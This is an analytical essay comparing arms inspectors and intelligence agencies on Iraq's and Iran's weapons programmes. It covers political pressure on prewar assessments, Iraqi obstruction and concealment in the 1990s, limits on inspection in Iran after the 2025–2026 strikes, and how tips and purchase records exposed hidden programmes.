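The US commission found no evidence that analysts had changed any judgement because of political pressure. Its staff questioned those who had worked on the prewar assessments, and all of them denied it. The CIA's ombudsman had reached the same conclusion after confidential interviews. He thought Iraq analysts had worked under more pressure than any others in the agency's history, but he meant the pressure of producing so much work for such senior officials over so long a period.

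The Committee of Privy Counsellors also found no sign that officials' policy concerns had skewed JIC assessments. On the day the committee reported, Blair told Parliament that this was the fourth inquiry to find that nobody had lied or made up the intelligence (Hansard, 2004).

Many critics, however, allege something subtler than lying. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004), an extract from the report by Cirincione and his co-authors, lists five signs of pressure in the United States:

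- Vice President Cheney repeatedly visited CIA headquarters.
- Officials demanded to see the raw intelligence.
- The agencies wrote the October 2002 estimate unusually fast.
- The estimate contained many dissents for a document meant to express a consensus.
- Political appointees at the Pentagon set up their own intelligence operation.

According to the extract, the change in the estimates "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. After the official inquiries reported, the Carnegie Endowment (2004) added that American assessments had been fairly reasonable until 2002, which looked more like a sudden shift than a failure of the whole system.

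The FPRI essay describes how such influence could work without an order. Officials keep asking the same question, and analysts learn which answers will satisfy them. Vincent Cannistraro, a former CIA official, said that ambitious analysts start to focus on what "your political masters want to hear". The commission knew about the repeated questioning but considered it legitimate, since officials are entitled to test the evidence behind a judgement. Cannistraro and the commission could both be right about the same meeting, because an analyst can still infer from a vice president's honest question which answer he hopes to hear.

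The essay also reports that Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, tried for months to follow up information from Iraq's foreign minister, Naji Sabri, whom French intelligence had recruited. Sabri reported through intermediaries that Iraq had no mobile biological plants. When one of Drumheller's subordinates asked for a meeting at headquarters about the report, someone told him that the issue was no longer intelligence but "regime change". If the story is accurate, it is strong evidence that policy affected which leads the agency pursued, even if no analyst changed any wording.

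The jump in the chemical weapons estimate is more ambiguous. Earlier assessments had never put Iraq's stock above 100 tonnes. The FPRI essay says the new upper limit of 500 tonnes came from the size of the stockpile before the 1991 war, not from new information. The commission traced it mainly to gaps in Iraq's accounts and Iraq's capacity to produce more. Satellite images showed more activity at ammunition depots, which led analysts to think Iraq had added to the stock, but the satellites had also started photographing those depots more often.

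Two analysts at the army's ground intelligence center later complained that the official in charge of the estimate had deliberately left out their lower figure of 10 to 100 tonnes. The commission rejected the complaint because the center had passed up several chances to record a dissent, but this does not explain why the center kept quiet.

Some of the main errors came too early for pressure over the invasion to have caused them. The CIA decided in April 2001 that the tubes were for centrifuges. A month later, the JIC reported that Iraq was becoming bolder in its banned activities. Both judgements came before the September 11 attacks and more than a year before the summer of 2002, when, according to the FPRI essay, the pressure began.

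*Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?* avoids this difficulty by starting earlier, arguing that politics had distorted American intelligence on Iraq since 1991. After the Cold War, the armed forces needed a new kind of enemy to justify their size, and Iraq became the model. From the mid-1990s Washington also wanted to remove Saddam, which made it awkward to accept that inspectors had succeeded. The chapter presents this as a hypothesis, since many records remain secret. The hypothesis explains why good news about Iraq got so little attention, but it fits less well with the agencies' fairly cautious nuclear judgement of December 2000.

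The commission based its finding heavily on what analysts said about themselves, and people may not notice or admit that they have adjusted to their superiors' wishes. *Wilful Blindness* points out that the commission did not examine how policymakers used the intelligence. In the commission's own report, the Energy Department analyst also admitted that the department had not wanted to contradict the nuclear case before the war. Most likely, analysts sincerely believed Iraq had weapons, and their governments' plans made doubts riskier to express and caveats easier to drop.

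### Pressures on the inspectors

Baute thinks inspectors were better protected from political pressure than national analysts, who may feel pressure to follow one political line. He argues that having 137 member states forced the IAEA to keep its distance from any single political agenda. He also recommends hiring experts from different regions and having more than one person cover each sensitive subject.

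This protection works best when the member states disagree, as they did over Iraq. By 1997, according to Freedman, Russia and China were constantly challenging UNSCOM's chairman, and France seemed to share their view that the existing policy had gone as far as it could. The United States and Britain wanted to keep up the pressure. An inspector who leaned towards either side could expect the other to object.

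A large membership offers less protection against a mistake that all the members share. The commission notes that Western intelligence services exchanged reports on Iraq without identifying their sources, so several services could unknowingly repeat the same informant's claims and seem to confirm each other. An inspectorate that received reports from all of them could have made the same error if it had been unable to visit the sites.

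UNSCOM was also less independent than Baute's argument might suggest. Its inspectors worked in a national capacity, and Britain briefed some of them before they went to Iraq and questioned them afterwards. In May and June 1998, British officials met UNSCOM representatives to discuss how to publicise the discovery of traces of VX on Iraqi missile warheads. They dropped the plan when someone leaked the finding to the press. Scott Ritter, an inspector who attended the discussions, described a wider campaign to spread doubtful information, but the Butler Review found only this one episode. UNMOVIC's inspectors, by contrast, were UN employees, and Britain neither briefed them individually nor expected official reports from them.

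The IAEA had its own reason to be suspicious, because it too had missed Iraq's secret program before 1991. Baute calls this a mistake of the whole international community, which is fair but also spreads the blame beyond his employer, the IAEA. The embarrassment led the agency to seek more information and wider access, and in 1997 its member states adopted a protocol that gave inspectors both. The agency also assumed the worst about what Iraq knew, but did not treat that knowledge as evidence that Iraq was building a weapon.

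Blix began with much the same suspicion as the intelligence agencies. The Butler Review quotes his later account of his "gut feelings, which I kept to myself", that Iraq was still engaged in banned activities and had kept banned items. Unlike the agencies, he kept this suspicion out of his findings and let it weaken as inspectors visited sites and found nothing.

Inspectors have reasons to err in the other direction, by understating a threat. By early 2003 some people thought war or peace depended on the inspectors' reports, and an inspector who wanted to prevent a war might have played down bad news. Blix's reports do not fit this suspicion well. In the weeks before the invasion he told the UN that Iraq had made more progress with VX than it had declared, and that 10,000 litres of anthrax might still exist. If anything, his warnings about old stocks proved too pessimistic.

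The IAEA is harder to clear of a bias towards reassurance. It had told the Security Council in 1997 that it understood Iraq's nuclear program, so finding a large new one would have raised questions about its earlier work. Its reassuring conclusion in March 2003 therefore suited its reputation. But it published its reasons, and a hostile search team with free access to the country did not overturn the conclusion.

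### Differences of kind and degree

Several of these incentives affect both inspectors and intelligence agencies, and differ only in strength. Both remember past failures, dislike withdrawing published judgements, and can hold a widely shared belief that turns out to be wrong. Inspectors answer to many states, which weakens political pressure on them but does not remove it. This protection shrinks as those states come to agree or as one of them supplies more of the staff and information.

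Unlike an inspectorate, which has no troops, an intelligence agency has to help its own government prepare for war. It must warn that government and help protect its troops, which gives it a lasting reason to think about the worst case.

Inspectors are also easier to challenge than intelligence agencies when they raise a false alarm. A state accused of cheating by inspectors can answer them in front of the other members, using its own records and engineers. Iraq could dispute the finding on the Al Samoud 2, but it could not reply to a secret American estimate. Inspectors therefore risk embarrassment whether they miss a weapon or report one that doesn't exist, while an agency may never have to defend a false accusation.

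Unlike satellites, inspectors need the other state's permission and have to keep working with the same officials, which could make them too gentle. In December 1998, UNSCOM's chairman reported Iraq's obstruction to the Security Council. American and British air strikes followed immediately, and Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years. The inspections of 2002–2003 are a poor test of this incentive, because Iraq then had more to lose by ending them. According to a review of Blix's book in The New York Review of Books, he had no doubt that Iraq would never have let his teams in without the American military build-up. Inspectors without such backing would have much more reason to avoid offending their hosts.

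## Restricted access and deception by the inspected state

The inspected state must let inspectors in before they can find a solid wall where an informant described a doorway, or match a rocket tube to a committee's minutes. In the 1990s Iraq let inspectors into the country but worked hard to limit what they learned.

### Iraq's methods in the 1990s

Iraq first tried to hide its uranium enrichment program by moving equipment. Workers had stripped Tarmiya, its main plant for enriching uranium with electromagnets, before inspectors first saw it in May 1991, and the team could not tell what it had been for. In June guards turned inspectors away from a barracks west of Baghdad, and the equipment was gone by the time they got in. A few days later, at a military site near Falluja, inspectors saw trucks loaded with enrichment magnets leaving by another gate and photographed the convoy while Iraqi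 guards fired warning shots. In July Iraq admitted to the enrichment program, which it had left out of its April declaration.

Iraq also cleaned up or repurposed buildings. It demolished buildings at Salman Pak, a biological weapons site, shortly before the first biological inspection in August 1991. It passed off Al Hakam, its main anthrax factory, as an animal feed plant for four years.

Iraq also controlled who spoke to inspectors. A few senior scientists and officials answered for whole programs, and minders usually sat in when inspectors questioned anyone else. The answers agreed with each other, but that was weak evidence they were true, because the same people had prepared them.

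Iraq's admissions usually followed the inspectors' discoveries. UNSCOM found that Iraq had imported far more of the nutrient used to grow bacteria than its hospitals could need. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. It dropped that denial in August, after Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan. Iraq had protected the program's secrets for four years by admitting as little as possible, but this also gave inspectors good reason to treat each new account as incomplete.

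### Four days in a car park

The best-known confrontation was over the nuclear program's documents. On 23 September 1991 David Kay led a team of 44 on a surprise visit to a building in Baghdad, where they found a large collection of documents. Iraqi officials held the team there for hours and confiscated the documents, then returned some of them early the next morning.

Later that day the team searched a second building, the headquarters of the secret nuclear program, and found staff and purchasing records. Kay refused to give up the records, and Iraq would not let the team leave with them. The inspectors stayed in the car park for four days and slept in their vehicles. They used a satellite telephone to report their findings and give interviews to foreign broadcasters. Iraq accused Kay of working for American intelligence.

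The Security Council demanded that Iraq release the team with its documents, and renewed military action was a real prospect only seven months after the war. Iraq gave way on 28 September. Under the settlement, inspectors and Iraqi officials jointly inventoried the papers, and the inspectors kept them. The documents from the two buildings included a progress report on the design of a nuclear weapon. Iraq had denied such work, but admitted in October that it had studied how to build a bomb.

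In July 1992 Iraq refused to let an UNSCOM team into the agriculture ministry, where the team expected to find weapons records. The inspectors waited outside for 17 days and withdrew after a man tried to stab one of them. Under threat of force, Iraq then admitted a different team, which found nothing of interest. The Security Council had secured access, but probably too late to help the inspectors, because Iraq had had more than three weeks to empty the building.

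### The cost of destroying weapons in secret

In the summer of 1991, Iraq destroyed many of its undeclared missiles and chemical and biological weapons without telling the UN, although the ceasefire terms required international supervision. Iraq admitted destroying missiles and chemical weapons in March 1992. It said nothing about the biological weapons until 1995.

Supervised destruction gives both sides a record. UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of about 690 tonnes of chemical agent, and that material was not part of the later dispute over missing stocks. For the weapons it destroyed without supervision, Iraq had poor records, damaged fragments and the word of officials who had lied before. Iraq would also have claimed to have destroyed these weapons if it had hidden them, so the claim was almost worthless as evidence.

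Iraq could not easily restore its credibility by becoming honest, because each correction confirmed that the previous account had been false. Iraq replaced its "full, final and complete" account of the biological program several times. Some officials probably no longer knew the right figures. Even the Iraq Survey Group, for example, could not establish how many R-400 bombs there had been.

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted Iran, which had fought Iraq for most of the 1980s, to think he might still have weapons of mass destruction. He was therefore trying to convince the UN that he had disarmed while leaving Iran in doubt, which may help explain why Iraq's cooperation often looked half-hearted.

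### Open buildings and guarded interviews

By 2002 the inspectors had no trouble getting into buildings. Iraq also gave the IAEA more than 7,000 pages of documents, some of which the agency had asked for during inspections. People were much harder to reach, even though resolution 1441 gave inspectors the right to question them in private.

In its final account, the IAEA said it had interviewed 17 people under this power, choosing both the people and the places. At first the interviewees refused to talk without an Iraqi observer. Later they agreed to come alone but asked that the interviews be taped. Only two eventually agreed to speak in private without a tape.

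A tape could protect a scientist by proving that he had not betrayed any secrets, but it also let officials check everything he said. Revealing anything would have been almost as risky as with an observer in the room. UNMOVIC had similar trouble. Blix told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that only 10 of the 38 people his staff had asked for private interviews had accepted his terms, seven of them in the previous week.

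The IAEA still found most of its interviews a significant help. This is plausible because an engineer can explain a technical choice, such as the tubes' tolerances, even with an official listening. The restrictions mattered more for questions that only a person could answer, such as whether Saddam had ordered work that left no written record.

Iraqis might have spoken more freely in interviews abroad. The IAEA had settled the arrangements, including where to hold the interviews, how to choose the people and what guarantees to offer anyone who wanted asylum, but the war began before it could use these arrangements. It did interview three Iraqi exiles, but they could say less about what Iraq was doing in 2003 because they had already left.

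### How much of the access came from the threat of invasion

Iraq gave inspectors much of their access in 2002–2003 because of the threat of war. It agreed on 16 September 2002 to take them back, four days after President Bush demanded at the UN that it disarm. It cooperated more as the invasion approached. It began destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles on 1 March 2003, around the time most of UNMOVIC's private interviews took place.

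Iraq also wanted an end to sanctions and hoped that cooperation would strengthen the governments that opposed a war. But sanctions and diplomatic support had not been enough to get Iraq to readmit inspectors before the American military build-up, so Blix was probably right that it would not have done so without the troops.

The military threat that got inspectors into Iraq would be hard to repeat. Only a very strong state can credibly threaten to invade, and only against a much weaker one. It is also expensive to keep a large army waiting in the desert, and its commanders want to fight before the summer heat. In March 2003 the IAEA still wanted two to three months to finish its inspections, which was longer than the military timetable allowed.

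Threats also work badly on a government that expects to be punished whether or not it complies. In 1997 the US secretary of state said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. Saddam then had less to gain by cooperating, and over the next two years he obstructed inspectors more openly.

Rewards can also secure access without the threat of invasion. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted unusually close monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran then cut back the monitoring in stages. That access lasted longer than UNMOVIC's few months, but it too depended on a bargain that either side could abandon.

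### Whether obstruction gives a state away

Sceptics argued that inspectors could confirm that a willing state had disarmed but could not expose one determined to cheat. The state chooses what to declare, knows its own territory and can move things while inspectors wait at the gate. If they come close to finding something, it can expel them. Vice President Cheney said in August 2002 that returning inspectors would provide "no assurance whatsoever" that Iraq was complying, and warned that their return might create false comfort.

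UNSCOM's experience in Iraq in the early 1990s gives this argument some support. Inspectors worked there for four years before Iraq admitted to a biological weapons program, while one of the program's main factories operated openly under a false description.

Inspectors reply that a state can rarely obstruct them unnoticed. They can use a locked gate, a departing convoy or a missing file to work out where to look, and they can report the obstruction to the other parties the same day. An intelligence agency watching from outside does not provoke these reactions, because the state does not have to answer its questions. This worked well for inspectors in Iraq in 1991. The convoy at Falluja was carrying enrichment equipment, and the papers in the car park were valuable enough to justify the inspectors' four days of confinement.

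Obstruction shows only that a state does not want inspectors to see something. In 1997 and 1998 Iraq blocked inspectors from palaces and security offices, and many people took this as a sign of hidden weapons, although most of the weapons had been gone for years. Iraq was protecting Saddam Hussein's security, records of old programs and its own pride, and it knew that some inspectors had close ties to hostile governments.

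Obstruction is strong evidence that a state has broken its duty to give access, but much weaker evidence that it has weapons. States can also hide things without obstructing inspectors, as when an official takes a box of papers home before anyone asks for it. Sceptics of inspections were right that inspectors can miss small items like this. They were wrong about Iraq in 2003, because they also expected inspectors to miss hundreds of tonnes of chemical agent and a large nuclear effort.

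### Iran after the June 2025 attacks

Iran shows what happens to inspectors' knowledge when access largely ends. It had already reduced their access before the attacks when, in February 2021, it stopped applying the protocol that gives inspectors wider access, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The agency then lost access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran was breaking its obligations.

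Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel started bombing that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

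Inspectors regained some access for a while. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, by February 2026 Iran had admitted them at least once to every undamaged facility except a power plant still under construction. In Cairo in September 2025, Iran and the IAEA had also agreed on procedures for wider inspections, but Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution on Iran's program. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped.

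Inspections in Iran have barely resumed. In June, after Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on ending the war, IAEA chief Rafael Grossi said inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). But by 19 November, inspectors had still not entered any of the sites bombed in 2025, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Their only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, an undamaged nuclear power plant that runs on Russian fuel.

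The IAEA's main worry is enriched uranium. It estimates that when the attacks began Iran had 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent, a short step from the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this and inferred the rest from operating records and information from Iran. Grossi has said the stock would be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In its June 2026 report, the IAEA said it could not give the stock's current size, composition or location. Nor could it say how many centrifuges Iran had or whether enrichment had stopped. It did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was, although Iran had declared it.

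Iran says it cannot allow normal inspections under threat of attack. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and that it asked the IAEA to keep what it learned confidential. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reports that on 15 November Iran's foreign ministry spokesman ruled out better cooperation while the situation lasted.

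Iran's fear is reasonable, since other states have bombed its declared nuclear sites twice and an inspector's report could help them choose targets. But the fear does not legally justify Iran's position. The IAEA holds that no circumstances allow Iran to suspend its safeguards agreement, the treaty that requires inspections. The agency also offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design at an office in Tehran, which would have postponed a visit. Iran has not accepted, perhaps because the design papers would reveal the plant's location.

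Iran's refusal to give inspectors access is visible, as the inspectors argue obstruction will be, but it is hard to interpret. A government that had moved its uranium to a secret plant would keep inspectors away. A government whose uranium was still buried under rubble might also keep them away if it feared that confirming the location would bring another raid.

### What intelligence agencies say about Iran

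American intelligence agencies have given more definite answers than the IAEA, but mostly to different questions. In an early assessment in June 2025, the Pentagon's intelligence agency said the strikes had set Iran back only "a few months", according to NPR's *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025). President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the enrichment program.

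A later estimate was somewhat more favourable to the strikes. According to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026), the agencies thought before June 2025 that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. After the strikes that month, they put it at nine months to a year, and two months of war in 2026 did not change that estimate. These figures come from anonymous officials and describe how fast Iran could build a bomb if it decided to, not whether it is building one.

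In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, gave the Senate written testimony that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the strikes. She left this out when she spoke, and when asked why, she said that time was short (Hall and Schneid, 2026, *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes*). She instead told the senators that before the new war Iran had been "trying to recover from the severe damage" to its nuclear infrastructure (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). Both statements could be true, since Iran could have been clearing rubble without installing centrifuges, but the spoken one sounds more alarming.

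Trump had told congressional leaders two weeks earlier that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks if the United States had not attacked. Judging by the published evidence, his own agencies did not support this claim. In 2002, by contrast, the American agencies' main judgements were too alarming.

Israeli intelligence has been more worried. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, says Israel believes Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into tunnels there in the autumn of 2025. If Iran did, Gabbard's written statement was at best incomplete, although Iran could have been storing the machines rather than preparing to use them. Inspectors could check this quickly if Iran let them into the tunnels.

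The agencies and the IAEA differ most clearly on the uranium's location. In April 2026 the United States said it knew where the material was buried, but inspectors considered the location far from certain, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Hunt for Iran’s Uranium Hindered by Monitoring Disruption* (2026). Associated Press' *UN nuclear chief* (2026) reported that Grossi guessed much of it was probably still at Isfahan. Both sides may therefore have had the same place in mind and differed mainly in how sure they were.

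Nobody has been able to search Iran as the Iraq Survey Group searched Iraq, so it is too early to say whose account is better. The IAEA's caution fits its evidence, but it leaves governments without an answer. The agency's reassuring statements are also weaker evidence than those it made about Iraq. Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency had "no evidence of Iran building a nuclear bomb", and ElBaradei told the Security Council much the same about Iraq in March 2003. But ElBaradei's inspectors had just spent more than three months going wherever they asked in Iraq, while Grossi's had not entered Iran's main enrichment plants for nearly nine months.

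## Finding hidden sites and using intelligence tips

Inspectors who may enter any building still have to choose which ones to enter. In 2002–2003 the IAEA inspected just over 1,600 buildings in Iraq in less than four months. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings big enough to hide a weapons laboratory, and one of them does. Inspectors who picked 1,600 at random would have a 1.6 per cent chance of finding it. A tip that is right only one time in fifty would give them a 2 per cent chance on a single visit.

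Inspectors can learn a great deal about a building once they are inside, but they need something to point them to it first. They therefore have good reason to follow tips, even when most of them come to nothing.

### What inspectors missed at Tuwaitha

The IAEA's record in Iraq before 1991 is the best argument against relying on inspectors alone. Its staff regularly visited Tuwaitha to check two research reactors, but the agency did not discover that Iraq was developing machines to enrich uranium in undeclared buildings at the same site. Davis and Kay estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that the program had cost $5–10 billion and employed about 27,000 people.

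The agency failed largely because its rules had it check only what a state declared. It could request a special inspection elsewhere but had never done so, and no government had asked it to in Iraq. Its directors also refused to work with intelligence agencies. Davis and Kay, who both served as inspectors in 1991, think the IAEA would probably have turned down secret information if anyone had offered it.

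The rules do not account for everything the inspectors missed. Iraq secretly made about 3 grams of plutonium in the larger of the two reactors and then separated it. That is a tiny fraction of what a bomb needs, but the inspectors were there to watch that reactor.

Intelligence agencies had no such rules, but they also missed the scale of the program, partly because of the method Iraq chose. Electromagnetic separation uses large magnets to bend a beam of uranium ions, and the lighter ones curve more sharply. The United States had used it for its first atomic bombs, then given it up as slow and inefficient. According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, American analysts had discounted the possibility that Iraq would use it. Independent experts made the same mistake. But Iraq had plenty of cheap electricity, and modern controls made the method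 more efficient. Iraq ordered the iron cores for its magnets from Europe in a rough form that would not arouse suspicion, then finished them at home.

Baute argues that the IAEA would have known more if it had already had the wider powers it gained in the 1990s, along with published information and help from other states. The argument is plausible for Tuwaitha, where inspectors needed only to walk into the next building, but less convincing for Tarmiya, the main enrichment plant, 45 km north of Baghdad. During the 1991 war, the coalition thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. An American aircraft diverted from another mission hit its largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out, and the coalition sent heavy bombers.

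The first inspectors at Tarmiya found a stripped building with an enormous power supply. While they were in Iraq, an engineer fled the country and described a huge electromagnetic enrichment project, which made the purpose of the power supply much clearer. Overhead images also showed Iraqis burying large metal discs, digging them up and moving them by truck. These images led the inspectors to pursue the convoy near Falluja.

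### Seven cases compared

In most of the later cases, too, someone other than the inspectors raised the alarm.

| Case | Who raised the suspicion | What inspectors did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment, 1991 | A defector, and governments with overhead images | Photographed the hidden equipment; Iraq then admitted the program |
| North Korea's plutonium, 1992 | American agencies had long watched the site; IAEA samples showed that the declaration was wrong | Asked to visit two suspected waste sites; North Korea refused |
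| Iraq's biological weapons, 1995 | Mainly UNSCOM, with sales records from suppliers and governments | Showed that Iraq's account of its purchases was false; Iraq then admitted making agents |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, 2002 | An exiled Iranian opposition group made it public; Western agencies may already have known | Visited in February 2003 and saw the centrifuges |
| Libya's nuclear program, 2003 | American and British agencies, by penetrating its supplier network | Checked Libya's account after it agreed to give up the program |
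| Syria's reactor, 2007 | Israeli and American agencies | Found uranium particles at the bombed site in 2008; judged in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, 2009 | American, British and French agencies; Iran told the IAEA days before they went public | Visited the following month |

Natanz shows how large a site inspectors can miss. In *Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*, ElBaradei (2003) said the IAEA had received information about the Iranian facilities the previous September. On his visit in February, he saw a pilot plant that was nearly ready to run and a much larger one under construction. Iran's agreement with the agency had not required it to give details of a new plant until late in construction, but during the visit Iran agreed to report new facilities much earlier.

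The first lead on Natanz did not come from an inspector. An exiled opposition group publicised the information, and it is still unclear where the group got it. If an intelligence agency passed it on, the agency deserves the credit.

The best case for inspectors is North Korea, which declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990. IAEA samples from the plant indicated that it had done so several times, which no satellite could have shown. But the inspectors were already at the right complex, which American agencies had been watching for years. They also needed American satellite images to locate two waste sites, and they never found out how much plutonium North Korea had made.

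In the cases in the table, inspectors rarely found an unknown site without help. They did best in countries where they were already working and could compare a state's declaration with samples or purchases. The table cannot be used to estimate how often inspectors or intelligence agencies succeed, because it omits any programs that both missed, as well as false alarms, the most damaging of which was Iraq in 2002.

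### Tracing Iraq's growth medium

UNSCOM first visited Al Hakam, the main factory in Iraq's biological program, in 1991. By then, according to UNMOVIC's *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003), Iraq had removed obvious signs of weapons work. Inspectors noted that some biological sites they saw could be used for civilian or weapons work, but they found no firm evidence of weapons work there. They also followed outside tips about suspected facilities, some supposedly underground, but found none that matched the descriptions.

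UNSCOM at first worked mostly on missiles and chemical weapons, which Iraq had declared and inspectors could start destroying at once. In the autumn of 1994, it reviewed all its information on Iraq's biological weapons program. FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program* describes how UNSCOM tried to draw up a "material balance", which compares what a state acquired with what inspectors can find or explain. Inspectors then interviewed more than 50 Iraqis.

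The most revealing item was growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. UNSCOM (1995) reported that an Iraqi purchasing body had imported nearly 39 tonnes of it in 1988. Iraq said this was for hospitals, which use small amounts to diagnose infections. But by Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. At that rate the shipment would have lasted almost two centuries, though the manufacturers guaranteed it for only four or five years.

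The packaging was also unsuited to hospital use. Growth medium spoils quickly once opened, so hospitals buy it in packs of up to 1 kg. Iraq's came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. The order left out the kinds that hospitals use most and included kinds suitable for growing anthrax and the bacteria that make botulinum toxin.

Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the 1991 war. It said none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq had not sent the affected hospitals any replacement, although it had tonnes to spare. When it produced documents to support part of this story, it later had to admit it had "recreated" them.

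Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake, but UNSCOM had evidence of more purchases in 1989 and 1990. These may explain why *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, The Trench's introduction to an account by former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, gives a higher total of 42 tonnes imported before 1991.

Other purchases also suggested a biological weapons program. Iraq had bought a spray dryer that could turn a bacterial slurry into particles of 1 to 10 thousandths of a millimetre, a good size for spreading a biological agent through the air. Iraq said the machine was for making biological pesticide, but Mathews writes that inspectors traced it to its supplier, who told them Iraq had wanted particles small enough to inhale. A potential supplier also confirmed that Iraq had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax, which Iraq denied.

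UNSCOM then had good reason to look again at Al Hakam. Iraq said it had built the factory to make animal feed, but the plans for the animal house included expensive filters for the air going in and out. Such filters make sense for experiments with infectious agents, but not for feeding animals. When inspectors asked for another building's ventilation plan, Iraq said that page was missing. Iraq had also falsified the paperwork for a fermenter, a tank for growing bacteria, by naming a different site as its destination.

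In December 1994, UNSCOM wrote to several governments to ask about sales of biological materials to Iraq. According to JTA, a Jewish news agency summarising a *New York Times* report, Israel supplied copies of documents that recorded sales of 10 tonnes of growth medium. JTA suggests that without them the inspectors might have had to clear Iraq, but this is hard to judge because UNSCOM also had evidence from suppliers and its own inspections. The inspectors had already identified the purchasing body when they wrote, so they could ask a precise question, and the answer was easier to check than a rumour about an underground bunker.

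None of this was direct proof. In its April 1995 report, UNSCOM said only that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought the materials for biological weapons and used some of them. But according to a later UN account quoted by FAS, UNSCOM had reached an "unequivocal" conclusion by February. Iraq's admission on 1 July may have made the earlier judgement seem firmer in retrospect.

UNSCOM's reasoning resembled that of intelligence agencies in 2002, which mistakenly treated gaps in Iraq's accounts as a sign of hidden weapons, but UNSCOM had much more than a gap to go on. It had the wrong drums, the wrong kinds of medium and a supplier's account of what the customer wanted. It was also asking whether Iraq had once made biological agents, which is easier to infer from old purchases than whether any agent was left.

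### What Hussein Kamel's defection added

UNSCOM presented its evidence of Iraq's biological program to the Security Council in April 1995, and Iraq admitted on 1 July that it had made biological agents, all before Kamel defected on 7 August. Yet Mathews complains that every senior American official, including President Bush, later repeated the claim that inspectors had discovered the program only because of a defector.

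His departure still added a great deal, mainly by frightening his own government. According to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), Iraq had threatened before the defection to stop cooperating unless the Security Council made progress towards lifting sanctions by the end of August. It dropped the threat within a week of the defection. On 17 August it withdrew the "full, final and complete" account of its biological program that it had handed over 13 days earlier. It now admitted to more agents and sites, and said it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads.

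Three days later, UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, publicly complained that Iraq had not given him a single document. As he prepared to leave for the airfield, an Iraqi general suggested stopping on the way at a farm that had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house, the team found boxes holding more than half a million pages, mostly about the nuclear program. Iraq blamed Kamel for hiding everything. It later admitted that in 1991 a "high authority" had ordered weapons sites to pack up their important papers for the security services to collect.

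Ekeus met Kamel only after this, on his way home through Jordan, so Iraq had made its biggest disclosures before UNSCOM heard anything from Kamel. In The Christian Science Monitor's *How Arms Sleuths Battle Iraqi Deceit*, Ekeus said he thought the government gave way because of the defection. Mathews quotes him as saying that the defection brought "additional confirmation" but few new details. That may accurately describe what Kamel told him in person, but it greatly understates how much Iraq revealed because it feared what Kamel might say.

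The journalist Robin Wright told PBS that before the defection, many inspectors believed Saddam had handed over most of his weapons and were ready to say so. Her account does not fit UNSCOM's biological work, but it is better supported on missiles and chemical weapons. In June 1995, Ekeus had reported that most of the work in those two areas was done. After the defection, Iraq admitted that it had made engines for Scud-type missiles and that its VX program had been much larger than it had declared. It had overstated the number of missiles it destroyed in 1991, claiming 89 instead of 83, to help conceal the engines.

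The inspectors had found the biological program mostly by themselves, with some help from governments, but they had too readily accepted Iraq's account on other matters. UNSCOM (1999) later divided its disarmament record into the periods before and after Kamel left.

Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons and that he had ordered the destruction of its chemical weapons. The Iraq Survey Group's findings largely support him. Officials who cited his defection to show that inspections did not work seldom mentioned this part of his testimony.

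### How tips reach inspectors

In 1991 the inspectors' target list came from agents' reports and overhead images. Davis and Kay explain that each entry included a reason to visit. If the heads of UNSCOM and the IAEA thought a visit was worthwhile, they assembled a team with the right skills. What the team found then helped them interpret the next lead. One tip from American intelligence led to the nuclear documents that Iraq tried to keep by trapping Kay's team in a car park. The building where the team found them was across the street from hotels that inspectors had used for months.

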